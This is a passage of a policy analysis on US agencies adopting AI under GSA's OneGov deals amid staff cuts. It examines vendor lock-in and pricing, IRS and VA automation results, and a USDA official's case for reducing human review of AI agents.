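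No union appears to have taken a public position on the OneGov agreements. AFGE's model clauses and Huddleston's remarks came before the agreements, and Local 777's demands apply to AI at work in general. The unions object to AI replacing workers, whatever the product or its price. Officials sometimes say this won't happen. Robles reported that the VA said in July 2026 that AI would not replace its claims processors, but a union can't enforce such a statement as it could a contract.

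### What happens when the cheap period ends

Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, thinks the $1 price itself is the problem. In a March 2026 paper described in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, she argued that a nominal price makes a purchase look low-risk while the real costs arrive later. Staff build the chatbot into their routines during the cheap period. When that period ends, an agency that wants to leave must pay for another product and change habits its staff have formed over months. The vendor knows this, so the agency bargains from a weaker position. Federal purchasing rules already warn against below-cost entry pricing for this reason.

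She calls this behavioural lock-in, to distinguish it from technical lock-in, where data or software won't work with a rival's product. She used herself as an example, saying she would "weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. She advised agencies to secure future terms, and the ability to walk away, while the tools were still cheap, because "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal."

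Mike Horton, who was the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer until November 2025, had made a cruder version of the argument. In FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, from February 2026, he said the vendors wanted agencies to build their workflows around a product so that leaving would be too much trouble when the price rose. He also complained that agencies, not vendors, were paying to integrate the tools. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, replied that an agency buying at full price would have had to pay for integration too. She is right, but her answer doesn't address the difficulty of leaving.

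Barbaccia was more relaxed about a price rise. In December 2025 he told FedScoop that he didn't expect the price to stay at $1. He expected vendors to come back with each agency's usage, the cost of serving it and the return they wanted, which would give the government "fact-based pricing".

The 2026 renewals partly support him, since OpenAI and Anthropic now charge for use. These terms are also better than some buyers had reason to expect. In August the reseller Carahsoft was still telling Gemini customers that they would have to renew at a per-user price, and its ChatGPT page tied prices to the number of users. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), which summarises GSA's own pages, the new agreement also includes most-favoured pricing (a promise about the prices that other customers get) and a review after one year, and requires OpenAI to give GSA data on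 usage and savings.

Barbaccia was too hopeful about transparency. The published terms state the discount but not the vendor's costs, and Gartner complains that vendors don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. An analyst at the research firm Forrester also warned, in a post Wilkinson quotes, that a few heavy users can account for much of a bill. An agency should expect this if it relies on its most enthusiastic users to cover for lost colleagues.

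Tillipman's prediction looks too strong as worded, since agencies with no leverage would probably not have got half price until the end of 2028. But a discount from a list price the vendor sets is weak evidence of bargaining power, and nobody knows what agencies would have paid without the year of $1 pricing. The interruption of Claude earlier in 2026 showed that agencies can change chatbots when the president orders it, but it gives little indication of whether they would do so to save money.

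Current prices provide a better test, because Gemini is still nearly free while agencies pay by use for ChatGPT and Claude. Agencies may stay with the more expensive products out of habit or because they find them better for the work. OpenAI's usage data could help show which reason applies if GSA publishes it.

The staff cuts strengthen Tillipman's argument. An agency can refuse a bad price if its employees can still do the work without the chatbot. An agency that has used the chatbot to cover for people who left would first have to hire and train replacements, and the vendor knows that. Agencies also have fewer people to do the negotiating. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, describes the department's purchasing workforce as "hollowed out" by retirements, buyouts and layoffs, and GSA has lost many of its staff too.

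## What happened where agencies lost staff and adopted AI

Most of the evidence from agencies that lost staff while adopting AI concerns purpose-built systems, such as phone bots and programs that pick tax returns for audit. It therefore bears more directly on whether AI in general can make up for lost staff than on whether the OneGov chatbots can. These agencies count the returns they process, the calls they answer and the claims they decide, so their records show whether they maintained output with fewer people. It is much harder to tell why, because the same agencies also hired replacements, moved staff between jobs, ordered overtime or let some work fall behind.

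### The tax agency's AI projects

The IRS, the best-documented case, lost more than a quarter of its roughly 100,000 employees, as Rogelberg reported in *It’s hard to know exactly what the objective of DOGE was* (2026). About 40 percent of its IT staff and 80 percent of its executives left in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds*.

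The agency had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, 77 of them still in development, according to GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). Its first public list, in 2022, had 10. Part of the growth came from better record-keeping, since 43 of the projects had begun before that list came out but did not appear on the agency's internal list until 2023 or later.

Many of these systems do not replace staff. In most tax compliance and fraud uses, a program scores returns or flags anomalies, and an employee then decides whether to open an audit or investigation. Such a program can make auditors more productive, but it still depends on them. One official told GAO that the IRS might stop using a model that ranks returns for audit because there might be nobody left to do the audits. Fewer audits also produce less data for training the next model.

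Other projects did aim to save labour. The IRS expected AI tools that translate its old computer code, some of it in a 60-year-old language, to let it manage with fewer staff who can work with that code. By September 2025 it had retired two of these tools, though the Treasury's chief information officer wanted a new commercial one. He also wanted the IRS to build fewer AI products of its own and use more commercial ones with GSA's security approval. Buying products would suit an agency short of AI specialists, but a general chatbot can't do the job of a system trained on audit results.

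The cuts included people who ran these projects. Between January and May 2025, the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full or part time, about a tenth of its staff. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its people, including contractors. The chief technology officer's AI team lost half of its staff and two support contracts, and stopped or paused work on 10 of its 11 projects. The purchasing office lost over 40 percent of its staff, and about 80 percent of the agency's AI uses involve a contract. The IRS later rehired some of the AI specialists it had dismissed, but assigned many of them to other work to fill gaps.

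There is good evidence that the staff cuts slowed the IRS's AI work. Evidence that AI made up for the cuts is much harder to find, partly because the agency did not collect it. More than a quarter of the entries in its AI inventory stated no expected benefit. Its performance measures covered how well a model worked technically. GAO suggested staff time saved as an example of what it should measure. The IRS had also not worked out which AI skills it needed or how to replace those it had lost.

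The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations. In a letter of 25 February 2026, printed with the audit, IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano promised AI training for the whole workforce and a plan to close the skills gaps through hiring and training. GAO lists all eight as open, pending an update it expected from the IRS in autumn 2026.

Bisignano, who also runs the Social Security Administration, does not think the IRS is short of people. He said the IRS often misses the rewards of technology "because someone isn't willing to let go of those two people", according to The Spokesman-Review. His argument is fair for a tool that finishes a whole task, because an agency saves no money if the people who used to do the task stay in the same jobs, but it is weaker for a tool whose results go to an auditor.

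In October 2026 the US tax chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS" to get more out of the agency's workforce (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). By then the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people that year, yet its headcount had barely changed, so about as many must have left. The plan is too new to have results.

### The 2026 tax season

The 2025 tax season came too early to test whether AI could make up for the lost staff. The IRS required departing employees in its filing-season units to stay until after the April deadline, and those units ended the season with about as many staff as in 2024, according to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026). More than 5,000 of the units' employees left through that year's resignation and early-retirement offers, and the 2026 season was the first without them.

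The tax filing season went better than many people had feared. The IRS processed nearly 139 million individual returns and issued more than 90 million refunds, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026). The service is an independent organisation within the IRS that helps taxpayers in difficulty. Its head, Erin Collins, said the agency's continued investment in technology was a main reason the season went well.

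At a hearing in April, a senator asked Bisignano whether the agency could do a better job with fewer people. He replied, "The numbers are showing that," and cited 98 million refunds paid within 21 days, according to FedScoop. The Taxpayer Advocate counted fewer refunds for the whole season, so Bisignano was probably counting something else.

However, most of this success came from ordinary automation. About 98 percent of the returns arrived electronically, and computers handled most of them without trouble. This was largely true before the cuts too. In 2025, taxpayers filed 94 percent of individual returns electronically, according to an Associated Press report by Hussein. Staff cuts do little harm to work that computers were already doing, so phone service is a better test.

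| IRS phone service, filing season | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 50.2 million | 48.1 million |
| Calls answered by staff | 12.4 million | 9.9 million |
| Share answered by staff | 25% | 21% |
| Average time on hold | 8 minutes | 14 minutes |

The number of calls fell by only 4 percent, while the number that staff answered fell by 20 percent, so falling demand explains little of the drop in answered calls. Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS* reports a similar cut of 22 percent in customer service representatives during 2025. If AI had let each representative take many more calls, the number answered should have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of staff. The comparison is rough, because the IRS replaced some of those representatives late in the year with less experienced people.

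The IRS also chose to answer fewer calls. The same employees answer phones and handle letters and other paper cases, and in past years they had spent over a million hours a year waiting for calls. On the advice of Collins and others, the agency lowered its phone target so that some of them could work on paper cases. The Taxpayer Advocate Service judged the effect on the lines covered by that target to be modest, and the worst service was on other lines. Staff answered 31 percent of calls on the line for people who can't pay their full tax bill, after an average wait of 45 minutes, and 19 percent on the line for people whose returns the IRS had held on suspicion of identity theft.

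Bots may have handled some callers who did not reach a person. The IRS had 11 voice bots and two chatbots for taxpayers in June 2025, and GAO reports nearly 25 million sessions with them in the 2025 filing season, up from 5 million the year before. But that growth came before the departures affected phone service, and the sessions did not necessarily solve the taxpayers' problems.

The processing of paper tax returns better supports the claim that technology can offset staff cuts. The IRS digitised over 750,000 more paper returns in the 2026 season than in 2025, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Review of the 2026 Filing Season*. Bessent had described this kind of automation to Congress, and it reduces the typing staff have to do. Even the IRS does not know how many people it replaces. Officials had earlier been unsure what effect more scanning would have, and in January 2026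 they still could not say how many staff they needed to process returns, Bracken reported, citing GAO's findings. The agency buys the scanning under contract, so some of the labour may have moved to a contractor.

Identity theft cases take about 20 months to resolve, and more than half a million were unresolved at the end of the season. Such delays go back at least three years, so the staff cuts did not cause them, and AI has not eliminated them.

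Enforcement figures are harder to interpret because audits can take years. Bisignano told senators in April that enforcement revenue was up 12 percent in 2026, although the enforcement division had lost over 30 percent of its workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026). About $2 billion came from five cases. Some of this money probably comes from work that departed employees began, and any loss from having fewer auditors may take years to appear.

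Hiring and reassignment also helped keep the IRS running. The agency had to hire more than 2,000 people after the cuts (Cohn, 2026, *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*). It still missed its hiring goals for the season, which a watchdog found had affected service, and it temporarily moved hundreds of employees to cover the gaps (Newhouse, 2026, *IRS missed hiring goals for 2026 tax season*). It moved some IT employees with no direct tax experience to customer service and analysis against their will, according to an article posted by Rep. Neal's office (2026). If AI had already been covering for the lost staff, the IRS would not have needed to hire and reassign people, least of all to reassign technical employees who could have worked on the AI.

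2025 is a hard year for the IRS to match. The agency then had its largest workforce in many years and no major tax changes to carry out, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026). In 2026 it had to apply a new tax law with over 100 changes, which would have strained its phone lines at any staffing level. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration considers the reduced headcount "consistent with historical staffing", but also found that many experienced employees had left, according to Heckman's *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (2026). In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other senators began investigating whether Bisignano had misled Congress about staffing, according to Atkinson's *Warren, Dems investigate whether IRS CEO misled Congress* (2026).

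### Veterans' disability claims

The VA has kept processing disability claims at a high rate with fewer examiners, which seems to support the idea that AI can make up for staff cuts. According to Legis1, a site that covers Congress, the VA reported processing more than 2 million claims in fiscal year 2026, with accuracy above 94 percent. That figure is from around the time of a House hearing on 13 July, less than ten months into the fiscal year. The VA then had about 600,000 claims pending, or roughly three months' work at that pace, and had lost nearly 2,700 examiners since January 2025.

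AI is only one possible reason. A House hearing in April covered mandatory overtime, along with automation and AI, as ways to reduce the backlog, according to Govly's *Full Committee Oversight Hearing* (2026). Overtime replaces lost hours, but an agency can't rely on it forever. The VA had also hired more staff under the previous administration to handle a surge of claims after a 2022 law widened eligibility, according to The Fulcrum's *VA Announces Record Efficiency Amid Potential Staffing Cuts*. Its cuts therefore started from a higher base. The published totals don't separate claims that AI sped up from those that examiners finished by working longer.

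About 80 percent of the pending claims were at the stage where the VA gathers evidence, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. AI could help at that stage by sorting medical records, but it can't do much about records that another office hasn't sent.

At the July hearing, Robert Orifici, the VA's acting deputy chief information officer, said that AI only supports the staff and that a trained employee decides each disability claim, according to FedScoop. Representative Budzinski replied that the loss of examiners made it harder to keep people making those decisions. She said the errors she complained of had slowed production and made examiners feel like unpaid software testers. Legis1 connects the software-tester remark with the VA's main claims system, which the department began developing in 2009, so some of the frustration may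 be with old software rather than AI.

There is firmer evidence of errors in the VA's automated decisions on a related programme, benefits for the families of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. The VA's inspector general found legal or procedural problems in almost all of the decisions and letters it reviewed, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by GAO's chief scientist at the July hearing. About 8,000 decisions or letters left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely, FedScoop reported. Such faults don't necessarily mean that the VA paid the wrong amount, but they make a decision harder for a family to understand or challenge. Orifici's statement can still be true, because it was about disability claims and these were benefits for survivors.

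His assurance may also mean less as the tools improve. According to Thomas, the VA expects generative AI to take on document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication", a first pass at the decision itself. A trained employee would still decide, but an examiner with a production target and fewer colleagues has good reason to accept the AI's draft. The VA reported 367 AI uses in December 2025, up from 229 in 2024 and 40 in 2023.

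### Human review at the Department of Agriculture

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, concluded from the cuts that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". "We just don't have the resources anymore," he told a conference in October 2026, according to Will. He wanted AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, to do the work and then report back to staff.

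Rojas proposed giving each agent a minimal role and minimal access. It would run on its own only where the agency had a good system for managing risk, had analysed its networks, and had a "demilitarized zone", a buffer that separates internal systems from outside connections. The department would also monitor its networks and tools continuously, on the principle of trusting no user or program by default.

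These sensible security measures limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't catch an agent that stays within its permissions and gets the answer wrong. That may be acceptable for routine IT work, where a failure often shows up quickly and staff can reverse it. Using an agent to decide on a farmer's loan would be much riskier, though Rojas did not suggest doing so.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured human oversight of AI. He compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, since the adult remains responsible for the consequences. Accountability doesn't solve Rojas's problem of having too few people to do the checking.

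Rojas spoke for himself and gave no figures on how much work AI was doing or how much review had stopped, so his remarks are not evidence that AI has covered for lost staff at the department. They do weaken the assurance from Barbaccia and the VA that people will make the decisions, because review also takes staff time. An agency can raise its output by skipping review, but some of the extra work will contain errors that nobody has found yet.

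### Lost technologists and distrustful staff

Brookings argued in January 2026 that DOGE may have made it harder for agencies across the government to adopt AI. It said DOGE set out to modernise government technology but removed many of the people who could have done so, and made the remaining staff more suspicious of AI.

Brookings infers from federal job listings that many of the people hired for AI jobs were still on probation in February 2025, when they were easiest to dismiss. In 2024, about 9 percent of listed technical jobs, or 318 roles, called for AI skills, up from none in 2016. About a quarter of all the AI listings dated from 2024 or later, after President Biden ordered a hiring surge. The inference is reasonable, but not every listing leads to a hire, and the commentary doesn't count how many AI specialists lost their jobs. In GAO's audit, IRS officials confirmed that the agency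 had dismissed experienced AI specialists who were on probation. GSA also closed 18F, its unit of technologists.

The claim about distrust has less evidence. Brookings reasons that DOGE presented AI as a way to cut staff, so employees saw it as a threat to their jobs, and some in key positions may have quietly blocked or delayed pilots. The commentary previews a longer study that draws on interviews with current and former technologists, agencies' AI inventories and other government documents. It doesn't give the number of people interviewed or how many described such resistance. Technologists who watched DOGE close their teams may also be more critical than other employees.

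Evidence on AI use partly conflicts with the Brookings argument. An IRS official told GAO that demand for AI training had risen along with interest in the tools, and regular use at GSA grew to about 70 percent of staff even though the agency lost more than a third of its people. This evidence doesn't refute Brookings, because employees can use a chatbot every day and still resist a project that might eliminate their jobs. But it suggests that distrust has hindered chatbot use less than the loss of technologists has hindered purpose-built AI systems.
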